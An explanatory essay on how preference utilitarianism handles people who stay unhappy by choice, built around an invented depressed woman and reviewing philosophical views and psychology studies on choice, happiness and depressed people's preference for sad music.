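# Preference utilitarianism and people who choose to stay unhappy

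## What does preference utilitarianism say?

Preference utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right action is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. It usually rests on the view that people are better off the more they get of what they want. Older utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham counted pleasure and pain instead. During the twentieth century, economists largely replaced pleasure with preferences, and many moral philosophers did the same. The theory has difficulty with people who are unhappy and would rather not change.

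Ruth, an invented example, has been depressed for eleven years. When people ask, she says her life is going badly, and she means it. Her doctor proposes a different antidepressant, and she says no. She calmly turns down her sister's offer of a spare room in another town and a friend's offer to drive her to a choir every week. When the friend asks what she does want, she says she wants to stay where she is. She understands the offers, and nobody is pressuring her. Depression is an illness, and her refusals are not a fault in her. What should someone who measures her good by her preferences do for her?

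Anyone who takes those preferences at face value will leave her alone. Philips raised almost this case in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* (2001), a short essay against the theory. He wrote that some very depressed people may want above all to stay in bed, and may not even want to bother with their health. He asked whether they are then better off sick in bed than healthy and out walking in the woods. A defender of the theory has to reply that it depends on how much they want to be happy, which Philips found a strange thing to say. It is strange, but whether it is false depends on which part of the theory produces the answer and on what exactly we count as Ruth's preference.

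### A view of well-being and a rule for adding up

In the introduction to a collection of essays, *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams divided utilitarianism into three components. The first is that how good a situation is depends only on how well off the people in it are. The second is that we combine people's welfare by adding it up. The third is that we should judge actions by the situations they lead to. Preference utilitarians define how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied, and keep the rest of the theory.

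Preference utilitarians generally hold a desire theory of well-being. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) describes its simplest form, in which it is good in itself for a person to get what they want and bad in itself not to get it. The stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction or frustration matters. A desire counts as satisfied if the thing wanted comes about, even if the person never learns of it and feels nothing.

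John Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist, gave the adding-up rule its best-known modern argument in a 1977 paper that Sen and Williams reprint. Suppose you must choose between two social systems, and you choose as though you had the same chance of landing in any position in either. With *n* people in a society, at utility levels $U_1$ to $U_n$, you give each position a probability of $1/n$. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, and the expected utility of a society is then

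$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i ,$$

which is simply the average. So a person who judges impartially will rank societies by average utility, and for a population of fixed size that ranking is the same as a ranking by the total.

The $U$s come from preferences, and Harsanyi measured the strength of those preferences by the risks people accept. A man who pays \$5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of \$1,000 stands to win only 200 times his stake. If he is consistent, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the \$5. Harsanyi thought it right to give more weight to desires that people will take large risks to satisfy. That seems fair to a student who risks her life to get an education, but less obviously fair to Ruth. She will risk nothing to get well, so her wish to be well, if she has one, would get very little weight.

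Most of the difficulty in Ruth's case comes from the view of well-being, since it would arise even if she were the only person in the world. The adding-up rule creates one complication, because it also counts the preferences of her sister, her friend and her doctor, who all want her to say yes. Sen and Williams discuss a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it, and they doubt that the second desire deserves more weight just because it is stronger. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but that does not exclude the preferences here, because the people around Ruth wish her well. If enough of them wanted her to say yes strongly enough, the sum could favour the choir, but that would be for their sake. Only a view of well-being can settle whether the choir would be good for Ruth.

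### Choosing, wanting, endorsing and consenting

The word "preference" covers several attitudes that mostly travel together. In Ruth they come apart.

Other people can see what Ruth chooses. Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a revealed preference, and Ruth's refusals reveal a preference for her present life over each alternative. But they reveal it only relative to what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter. Similarly, if Ruth is convinced that no drug will work on her, she is choosing between depression and depression plus side effects, so her refusal of tablets doesn't show how she ranks depression against health.

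She may *want* something different. Strictly speaking, to prefer something is to want it more than something else. Ruth can spend years sincerely wanting to be well and still prefer staying as she is to each step that anyone proposes. This is no more contradictory than wanting to live abroad and turning down each job there.

To *endorse* something is to approve of it on reflection, and people do not endorse everything they want. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* retells the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with a drug. From then on, you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always at hand. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. You would satisfy an intense desire every day for the rest of your life, but hardly anyone thinks this would make your life better or would approve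 of living this way. Ruth's wish to be left alone may be like this, a strong desire that returns every morning but that she does not endorse.

Plant also describes a painter whose poverty and constant rejection make him miserable. He could become an accountant and be happier, but he judges, emphatically, that this would be a worse life for him. He and Ruth are both unhappy and decline to change, so a record of their choices would look much the same. But he endorses his life, while she calls hers bad. If reflective approval is what counts, his case gives us a reason to respect an unhappy choice, but hers does not yet.

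*Consent* is agreement to what somebody else proposes to do. Ruth might consent to see a specialist because her sister is in tears, even though she doesn't want to go or think it a good idea. She might also refuse a treatment whose results she would love to have. Her consent mainly affects what other people may do to her, and she can give or refuse it whether or not she would benefit.

So the rule "satisfy her preferences" can't guide anyone until we specify which preferences count. If we go by Ruth's choices, we leave her where she is. If we go by her own verdict on her life, we conclude that it is going badly and that she would welcome a change, though not which change. Harsanyi would have used her "true" preferences instead, those she would have with full information and careful reasoning, and other writers would discount any wants that people have lowered to fit poor options. Each proposal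 needs its own defence, and all of them depart from the simple idea that the theory started with.

### The rival views

Parfit sorted theories of well-being into desire theories, hedonism and objective list theories, and this classification is still standard. According to hedonism, well-being consists in happiness, understood as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. According to objective list theories, several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. These usually include knowledge, love and friendship, and may also include pleasure and satisfied desires.

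Hedonism and objective list theory can both easily explain why Ruth's life is bad for her. For the hedonist, it is bad because it feels bad, and a change would be good for her if it made her feel better, whatever she thinks of it beforehand. An objective list theorist would also point to the friends she no longer sees. Hedonism is harder to accept in the painter's case, because it implies that he is wrong about his own life and should take up accountancy. Much of the appeal of a preference standard comes from people's reluctance to tell him that.

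### Why count preferences at all?

Harsanyi's reason was a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The principle rests on a thought that the philosopher Peter Railton put more vividly, that a picture of a person's good would be intolerably alienated if that good might fail to engage him at all. It is hard to believe that you benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Philips, a critic of the theory, grants that it also suits democratic instincts, since it ranks nobody's tastes above anybody else's and gives experts no licence to run other people's lives.

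A second reason is that people care about things other than how they feel. Harsanyi said that when he gave a friend a present, his main purpose was to please the friend, and any pleasure of his own was secondary. The most famous argument of this type is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. If pleasant experience were the only thing that made a life good, it would be a mistake to refuse to plug in for life when the machine offered more of it. Yet many people do refuse, and feel that they would lose something by accepting. They want to write the novel, and the machine would only give them the impression of having written it. A desire theorist can take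 that at face value, since a desire is satisfied only when its object really comes about.

How much does the thought experiment prove? A hedonist can answer that people decline because they distrust the machine, or because they are attached to the life they already have. Turn the case around, and suppose that someone learns that her whole life so far has been inside the machine. She might well choose to stay in. If so, some of the resistance is a pull towards the familiar, and tells us little about the value of reality. I find it hard to believe that this accounts for all of the resistance,

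 a defender of Nozick might reply, since people go on caring whether their friends are real even after they have noticed the pull. That seems a fair reply, and the argument ends roughly in a draw. But for Ruth it cuts in an unexpected direction. Once we allow that people may reasonably want things other than happiness, we have also allowed that they may want things at the expense of happiness, and staying put can be one of them.

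The remaining, practical reason is that nobody has a gauge for pleasure. Philips recalls that as students he and his friends used one bite of a certain hamburger as their unit, and rated first kisses and Bergman films in bites. He came to see that they disagreed about the ratings because each of them was reporting how many bites he would give up for the experience, which is a preference. Economists also moved from pleasure to preferences. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that, without an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* says economists tend to use preferences because they can measure revealed preferences.

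This advantage applies only to choices, while a desire theory of well-being is about wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's approach and still treat preferences as states of mind. If so, someone who watches Ruth refuse the tablets has to guess at her preference, much as he would at her mood.

### Harsanyi, Hare and Singer

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, reached a different form of preference utilitarianism from Harsanyi's through the logic of moral language. He held that anyone who makes a moral judgement is prescribing for all similar cases, including those in which the person judging is on the receiving end. Someone who takes this seriously has to give other people's preferences the weight he would want for his own. In his essay in the Sen and Williams volume, Hare says that people who cheat him without his knowledge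 still harm his interests because he very much wants not to be cheated, an explanation that a hedonist could not give.

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty, was Hare's student, and told the Institute of Art and Ideas in *Mapping morality* (2022) that he had long shared Hare's position. He was a preference utilitarian for most of his career but had changed his mind by 2014, when he and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe*, a defence of the hedonistic utilitarianism of the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

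In *Twenty Questions*, an interview with the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, Singer explained why he gave up preference utilitarianism. When he and de Lazari-Radek began working together, he still called himself a preference utilitarian, with some doubts. Her criticism of the theory, which drew on Sidgwick, and her answer to the experience machine finally persuaded him to abandon it. Singer had also held for many years the more basic view, shared with David Hume, that practical reasoning must start from a desire, but Parfit's arguments had helped persuade him that some reasons for action are objective.

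That change matters for Ruth. If every reason starts from a desire, and the tablets would serve none of hers, she has no reason to take them. But if some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them, she may have a reason to take them even though she doesn't want to. In a post about the book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer asked whether having to make up our own minds makes whatever we choose right, and observed that people often decide from a limited or biased perspective.

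Objective reasons do not lead to hedonism by themselves, since objective list theorists believe in them too. The extra premise comes from Sidgwick, who thought that anyone who reflects on what is ultimately desirable will find that only conscious experiences have value in themselves. Nozick's experience machine puts this premise in doubt, so the argument for hedonism depends heavily on de Lazari-Radek's answer to him. In the interview, Singer says only that he is "currently inclined" to take happiness or pleasure as the ultimate good.

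Harsanyi rejected hedonism because it presupposed an outdated psychology on which people do everything for the sake of pleasure. The hedonism that Singer and de Lazari-Radek arrived at also escapes this objection. They can agree that people want all sorts of things, because their claim is about what is good for people. Following Sidgwick, they define pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings, when they have it, apprehend at least implicitly as desirable. A person's judgement of a feeling while she has it therefore still matters, but her choices don't determine what is good for her. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) accept the odd result that someone who knowingly picks the sorbet she likes less, to nobody's benefit, does something very slightly wrong. They add that calling an act wrong is different from blaming the person, and that blame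 needs its own justification. On their view, Ruth's life is going badly and her refusals don't change that, but it doesn't follow that she should be reproached.

### What is good, and what is evidence of it

The statement that preferences are the standard of a person's good can mean that a good life consists in having one's preferences satisfied, or that preferences are the best evidence we have of what is good for someone, whatever the good turns out to be. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, is the writer most closely associated with the second claim.

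According to Heathwood, economists moved from treating preferences as evidence of welfare to treating their satisfaction as welfare itself. Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, still believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He wanted to measure it in money, and saw that he could do so only indirectly, through people's desires and aversions. Later welfare economists kept the measure but dropped the belief about consciousness.

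If Ruth really is getting what she most prefers, and her life really is bad, then her case alone shows that a good life cannot consist in satisfying preferences of that sort. Preferences can still be evidence of what benefits people, just as fever is good evidence of infection even though some infections come without it. People generally know their own circumstances better than strangers do, and care more about the outcome, so their preferences will often be a good guide to what would benefit them. They may be a poor guide in some conditions, and depression may be one of these.

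Anyone who falls back on treating preferences as evidence of well-being needs another account of what well-being is, such as hedonism or the objective list. A hedonist can accept consulting people's preferences in practice. Plant, who leans towards hedonism, takes a similar view of life satisfaction, which surveys measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. He denies that well-being consists in life satisfaction, but still thinks it worth collecting because the question takes half a minute and lets people judge by their own standards.

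Ruth would presumably give a low number. Her answer and her refusals would then be conflicting evidence about her own good. Treating the refusals as evidence doesn't imply that they outweigh her answer. How much weight they deserve depends on how reliably people's choices track how their lives go, which psychologists can investigate.

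## How often do people choose what makes them less happy?

Most of the time, people say they would choose whatever they expect to make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put imaginary choices to 2,699 people in the United States. The option people said they would choose was also the one they expected to be happier with in 83 per cent of cases, and the two differed in about one case in six. The survey doesn't show whether these expectations were right, because nobody lived with the results. A friend who wants to help someone who is less happy than she could have been would need to know whether she knowingly preferred something else to happiness or was wrong about what would make her happy.

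### Utility in choosing and utility in living

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, drew the distinction that most of this research relies on in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening, which is close to what Bentham meant by the word. If $u(t)$ is how a person feels at moment $t$, the experienced utility of an episode that lasts until time $T$ is

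$$\int_0^T u(t)\,dt ,$$

the sum of all its moments. Between the two comes predicted utility, which is how good the person expects the outcome to feel. Harsanyi's lottery tickets measure decision utility, while a hedonist cares about experienced utility.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), a study by Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for a further 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by one degree, which made it less painful but still painful. When the volunteers had to choose which trial to repeat, about two thirds picked the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Kahneman attributed this to people judging a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its ending, and largely ignoring how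 long it lasted. The extra 30 seconds had no obvious benefit for the volunteers, so their choice looks like a mistake.

People also predict their own happiness badly because they forget that they will get used to things. *Ecological Engineering*, a paper on how people can arrange their surroundings to reach their goals, gives this explanation and uses the pursuit of higher incomes as its main example. The paper claims that more money adds little happiness beyond a certain threshold, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite later research in which income continues to predict well-being at high levels. This weakens the example, but the general point about getting used to things does not depend on it.

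### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found a possible cause in the brain for some of these gaps. Rats, much like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Berridge used these expressions to measure how much rats liked a taste, regardless of whether they worked to get it.

When many scientists still thought of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of it in some rats' brains. The rats stopped looking for food and would have starved without being fed, but they showed as many signs of pleasure as before when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat greedily, but they didn't seem to like the food more. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems, and that dopamine matters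 mainly for wanting. He and Robinson used this to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so a person can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

A rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels. "Wanting" in this research means a pull towards something, often triggered by a sight or smell, and doesn't include everything philosophers call a desire, such as a considered wish to finish a degree. Even so, the experiments make Parfit's example of the daily injection look less far-fetched, because they suggest how a strong desire could persist without pleasure. The opposite case, where someone would enjoy something but feels no pull towards it, may be more relevant to Ruth, who might enjoy the choir if she were already there.

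### Knowingly choosing the less happy option

People sometimes say outright that they would choose the option they think would make them less happy, so brain systems are not needed to explain every gap between choice and happiness. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative national sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One question offered a job that paid \$80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, or one that paid \$140,000 but had awkward hours and left time for only six. Respondents said which they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Among the Denver patients, 12 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. If these mismatches were careless answers, they should have been more evenly split.

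The students more often chose the option they expected to make them less happy, especially in decisions like the ones they faced in their own lives. The table leaves out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| What students would choose, and what they would give up | Chose the first, expected to be happier with the second | Chose the second, expected to be happier with the first |
|---|---:|---:|
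| A practical career over following an interest | 35% | 3% |
| More income over more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college over a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| Saving money over a visit to family | 12% | 5% |
| An orange over an apple | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange to check their method, because they could think of no reason other than enjoyment to pick one over the other. People nearly always chose the fruit they expected to make them happier.

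The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, which gives some indication of what people were getting in return for the happiness they gave up. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, and alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the students' answers. Adding the other eleven raised this only to 41 per cent. But four of them still predicted choice among people who expected the same happiness: a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. A one-point advantage in expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale of choice, and a one-point advantage in purpose went with a rise of 0.12.

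The survey gives a defender of preferences a good reply to anyone who treats every gap between choice and happiness as an error. A student who picks medicine over music may know that she would have more fun as a musician. Each respondent's choice and prediction rest on the same beliefs, so if the student says both that music would make her happier and that she would choose medicine, a bad forecast can't explain the difference.

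She could still be making a different kind of mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has argued that people trust considerations that look rational, such as pay, and give their own feelings too little weight even when they predict them correctly. The answers about money fit his view: in all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. His view explains less convincingly why people give weight to their families or to a sense of purpose. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, since someone who answers two similar questions may assume the answers should differ. When Benjamin and colleagues put the two questions to different people, the average gap shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

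The survey can show that people are willing to trade happiness for other things, but all the choices were hypothetical, so we can't tell whether people would be glad they had made the trade or whether their forecasts were right.

### A month without Facebook

An experiment on Facebook users came closer to real life. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 users before the 2018 American midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to give up their accounts for four weeks. They randomly chose some of those who would do it for less than \$102, paid them \$102 to deactivate, and used the rest as a comparison group.

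The people who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. Their self-reported well-being was slightly higher on average, by about 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. That is enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues also found improvements, though smaller ones, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), which studied about 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

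These users had been choosing something that made them slightly less happy, though they may have had good reason. They knew less about the news after leaving, and a person may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed. Their later behaviour suggests that this doesn't fully explain their choice. After the four weeks, the people who had left kept using Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for less money to leave again. Someone who already knew that Facebook made her less happy, and thought it was worth it, would have little reason to change her mind after a month away. Either the participants had learned something about their own lives or the break had weakened a habit. Kazeev and Phan favour an explanation based on habit and self-control, and argue that late-night scrolling is "not a revealed preference for anxiety, loneliness, or sleep deprivation". They point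 out that people often choose immediate rewards over what they want on reflection, and that companies design their products to exploit this.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied a different reason for staying. With real money at stake, they asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on, the average TikTok user wanted \$59 and the average Instagram user \$47. But if the other students at their college would leave too, users would pay an average of \$28 to leave TikTok and \$10 to leave Instagram. Many active users would rather the platform did not exist, but they use it because everyone else does and they don't want to be left out.

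A student in that position isn't necessarily making a mistake. Staying on may be her best option while her friends do, and she can't make them all leave. She also hasn't decided that something matters more than her happiness. Bursztyn and his colleagues asked about money, not mood, so their results don't directly show that anyone chose to be less happy. They do show that people can dislike a situation that each of them chooses to stay in. This is a problem for a theory that relies on revealed preferences, but much less of one for a theory based on which world people say they would prefer.

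### Letting a coin decide

Leaving a job or a marriage is a much bigger change than giving up an app for a month, and researchers can't order people to do it. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2020) studied people who would let a coin decide. He recruited them largely from followers of *Freakonomics*, a book he co-wrote. In January 2013 he opened a website for people who were struggling with a decision. They rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should stay as they were for at least that long. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. He surveyed people again after two and six months.

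Six months later, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. Without the coin toss, this result would be hard to interpret, because people who changed were also younger, poorer and less likely to be married, and they must have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Some of them probably left a job because they had a better one waiting. The coin toss avoids this problem because only luck determined who got heads and who got tails. If the heads group is happier on average, whatever its members went on to do, the coin toss must have caused the difference.

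Many people ignored it. On important questions, getting heads raised the chance of making the change by only about 11 percentage points. If the coin affects happiness only by getting people to change, then the whole difference in happiness between the groups comes from that small share, and Levitt could estimate the effect of changing by dividing one difference by the other:

$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{E[H \mid \text{heads}] - E[H \mid \text{tails}]}{E[A \mid \text{heads}] - E[A \mid \text{tails}]} ,$$

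where $H$ is happiness and $A$ is 1 for someone who made the change and 0 for someone who didn't. For important decisions after six months, his figures imply a gap of about 0.24 points between the groups. Dividing by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.15 points, which is very large.

The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.4 points. For quitting a job, the estimate is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale, and the interval runs from less than 1 to nearly 10. Two months after the toss, there was no clear effect on happiness. For less important decisions, such as whether to get a tattoo, there was no clear effect at either survey.

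The participants were unusual too. They were mostly young, educated and male, and were willing to consult a coin about important decisions, including ones about their marriages. They also reported their own behaviour and happiness, and many never answered the later surveys. Those who had obeyed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer, and Levitt reckons that this could account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. He also surveyed friends and relatives whom some participants had named. They reported much the same difference in happiness between participants who had made a change and those who hadn't, so the participants were probably not just exaggerating. But too few friends and relatives were surveyed to check the estimate based on the coin.

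Even if the effect is real, people's happiness alone doesn't show whether those who stayed were making a mistake. A woman who cares about her salary and her children's school as well as her own happiness will be undecided about quitting her job when the happiness she expects to gain roughly balances the other things she expects to lose. If a coin toss leads people like her to quit, they may well become happier on average even though they hadn't misjudged anything.

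Levitt also asked people, two months after the toss, whether they had made the right decision and whether they would make it again. Those who had changed because of the coin were considerably more likely to say yes to both. If people had really been balanced between happiness and other goods, those who changed would have had no reason to be more satisfied with their decision than those who stayed. Of the four studies, his comes closest to distinguishing a trade of happiness for other goods from a mistake, because chance decided who was pushed to change and people then judged the result by whatever mattered to them. It is still not conclusive, since people who have just left a husband or a job have a strong motive to believe that they were right, while those who stayed may feel that they have not decided anything yet.

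The study also suggests that people put off changes they expect to make. After two months, only half of those whose coin came up heads (change) had made the change, while three quarters of those who got tails (stay) had stayed. Even among people who had said they were certain to change, fewer than half had done so if the coin came up tails. By six months people were changing about as often as they had predicted, so some of the shortfall was delay. Levitt takes his results as evidence of status quo bias, a tendency to favour the present state of affairs simply because it is the present one, and suggests that people may be too cautious about large life changes.

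This caution may be greater in people who are already unhappy. Across all the decisions, getting heads raised the chance of having made the change six months later by 17 percentage points among participants who were less happy than average before the toss, and by 25 points among the happier ones. The less happy participants also seemed to gain more happiness when they did change, about 1.0 point against 0.3, though that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, some unhappy people are harder to persuade to change even though changing would make them happier, and a depressed person who turns down help may be an extreme case of something common. But everyone who came to the website was already undecided and wanted encouragement, whereas Ruth has made up her mind and turned down all the encouragement she has been offered.

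## Do some depressed people choose to stay sad?

Ruth says her life is going badly, yet she turns down every change people offer her. She may expect none of them to work, or she may want the low mood or something that comes with it. Most psychologists who study how depressed people manage their feelings have looked at the methods they use and how well those methods work. *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram, Joormann and colleagues, 2015) instead examines their aims, by testing whether depressed people choose to feel more or less sad when they have an easy way to do either.

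### Three experiments on sadness

The researchers ran three experiments, each comparing about thirty students whom an interviewer had diagnosed with depression to about thirty who didn't have it.

In one experiment, sixty-one women saw ten sad, ten happy and ten neutral pictures for two seconds each. After each picture, they pressed one key to see it again or another to look at a black screen. On average, the depressed women chose to see 5.43 of the ten sad pictures again, and the other women 3.62. The sad pictures made both groups equally sad, so a weaker reaction doesn't explain why the depressed women chose them more often.

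Both groups asked for nearly all the happy pictures, on average 9.67 out of 10 among the depressed women and 9.86 among the others. The depressed women also asked for 8.33 of the neutral ones. They avoided sad pictures more than any other kind, though less strongly than the comparison group did. Their stated wishes fit this pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their general wish to feel happy at 6.36 and their wish to feel sad at 2.07, compared with 6.83 and 1.40 among the other women.

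The difference was larger when participants could choose only one thing. Sixty-five women heard 30-second excerpts from two sad, two happy and two neutral instrumental pieces, then picked one to hear in full. The sad pieces included Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings*, and the happy ones included Offenbach's can-can. Sixty-two per cent of the depressed women picked a sad piece, compared with 24 per cent of the non-depressed women.

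Depressed people are sadder than others, and people may choose music to match their current mood. When the researchers took current mood into account, the depressed women were still more likely to choose sad music over happy music, but the difference in choosing sad over neutral music was no longer statistically significant. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Millgram and colleagues report that the odds of choosing sad over happy music were 6.5 times as high for depressed women as for the others, and the odds of choosing sad over neutral music were 9.1 times as high. The percentages in their chart imply ratios of only about 4.5 and 6.

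The remaining experiment separated what people aim for from how well they achieve it. The researchers taught 61 students, 46 of them women, to strengthen and weaken their reaction to a picture by giving the picture a different meaning, a technique called reappraisal. Everyone practised both. Then, for each of three sad and three happy pictures, they chose whether to strengthen or weaken their reaction and had 30 seconds to do it. The depressed students chose to strengthen their reactions to the sad pictures 58 per cent of the time, and the others 33 per cent. For the happy pictures, the figures were 76 and 78 per cent.

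The depressed students were about as good as the others at moving their feelings in the direction they had chosen. They found it no more difficult and reported trying just as hard. Those who more often chose to strengthen their reactions to the sad pictures also ended up sadder. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that some depressed people sometimes aim at sadness itself. But a student might also strengthen her reaction because she thinks it wrong to talk herself out of pity for someone who is suffering.

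### The same music for different reasons

In *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* (2019), Yoon, Verona and colleagues repeated the music experiment with the same six pieces and asked people to explain their choice in their own words. Of 38 depressed women, 21 chose a sad piece, compared with only five of 38 healthy women. But 13 of those 21 said they had chosen it because it was calming, relaxing or soothing. Only three gave a reason related to sadness or a dark mood.

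The depressed women also said that the music they chose made them feel more happy than sad, with average ratings of 3.5 and 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 8. They reported more happiness and less sadness while listening than at the start of the session. This comparison is rough because the first ratings measured their mood and the later ones measured how the music made them feel. It also includes the 17 depressed women who chose happy or neutral music. Still, it is evidence against the idea that they were trying to make themselves sadder.

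A choice among these six pieces can't show who is right, because a piece of music has several qualities at once. Suppose a listener values a piece according to how sad it is, $S$, and how calm it is, $C$:

$$V = aS + bC .$$

Sad music tends to be slow, so sadness and calm usually go together. If calm ($C$) always equalled sadness ($S$), the value of a piece would be $(a+b)S$. Someone who wants sadness and doesn't care about calm, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, would choose the saddest piece. Someone who dislikes sadness but puts up with it for the calm, with $a = -1$ and $b = 3$, would choose the same piece. These two people have the same revealed preference between pieces of music but opposite preferences about feeling sad.

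To distinguish a preference for sad music from a preference for calm music, an experimenter has to offer music that is sad but lively, or happy but calm. Yoon and colleagues played 84 pairs of ten-second film soundtrack clips to 36 depressed and 38 healthy women. When one clip was sad and calm and the other was happy and lively, the depressed women chose the sad one 47 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the healthy women. When the sad clip was lively, the two groups didn't clearly differ, so sadness alone didn't explain the depressed women's choices.

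Calm doesn't fully explain the choices either. When offered a sad, calm clip and a happy, calm one, the depressed women chose the sad clip 43 per cent of the time and the healthy women 20 per cent. But the women rated the calm happy clips as more energetic than the calm sad ones, so this difference may also partly reflect a preference for calm. Anxious people have a particular reason to want calm, and the depressed women were much more anxious than the others. When the researchers adjusted for anxiety, the groups no longer clearly differed in their choices among the six original pieces, but the depressed women's preference for calmer film clips remained.

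Yoon and colleagues also wanted to check the earlier interpretation because they worried that if depressed people choose sad music in order to feel sad, others will think they are partly to blame for their sadness. Depressed people wouldn't be to blame even if the interpretation were right, because a wish that comes from an illness is not a fault.

### Feeling like oneself

Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, proposed that sadness helps some depressed people feel like themselves. They relied on the theory of self-verification, associated with the psychologist William Swann, which holds that people like to have their beliefs about themselves confirmed, even unflattering ones, because a stable view of oneself makes the world easier to understand. They cited *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, a 1996 paper by Giesler, Josephs and Swann, among the evidence that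 people find such confirmation rewarding. They applied the idea to feelings, so that if a woman thinks of herself as a sad person, sadness may fit her view of herself better than cheerfulness does.

They tested this with 50 depressed patients from an outpatient clinic in Frankfurt and 50 people without depression. The average age was 41, and 44 per cent of the patients were men, so these patients were more typical of people with depression than the students in the earlier experiments. With the same six pieces, 51 per cent of the patients chose sad music, compared with 32 per cent of the people without depression. Participants then rated two reasons for their choice, that the music made them feel good and that it made them feel like themselves. Patients who chose sad music gave more weight to feeling like themselves, while people without depression who chose it gave more weight to feeling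 good. Patients who chose happy music mostly did so to feel good.

This supports self-verification, but less strongly than it seems to. Neither question mentioned calm. A patient who found the Barber soothing might hesitate to say it made her feel good, and "like myself" was the only other answer available. The numbers are also small and hard to reconcile, since the percentages imply that about 41 people chose sad music, but the statistical test of their motives appears to include only 23. When Arens and Stangier asked about sadness in general, the patients agreed much more than the others that it can confirm their view of themselves, with average ratings of 3.1 and 1.8. But they agreed slightly more with the statement that sadness can make them feel calm, good or alive, which they rated 3.3.

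Arens and Stangier suggest that the women in Yoon's experiment may have found sad music calming because it matched their view of themselves, without realizing that this was why. That may be true, but one could reinterpret almost any reason a person gives in the same way. We would need separate evidence that the match caused the calm.

A simpler explanation is that people want the feelings they are used to. People who often feel angry or afraid want to feel those emotions more than other people do, and people with low self-esteem make less effort to improve a sad mood, partly because the mood is familiar. Millgram, Huppert and Tamir (2020), in *Emotion Goals in Psychopathology*, describe a similar pattern in bipolar disorder, in which moods swing between high and low. People at higher risk of the disorder wanted more changeable moods than people at lower risk did. These are correlations, though,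 so people may instead have certain feelings often because they seek them out.

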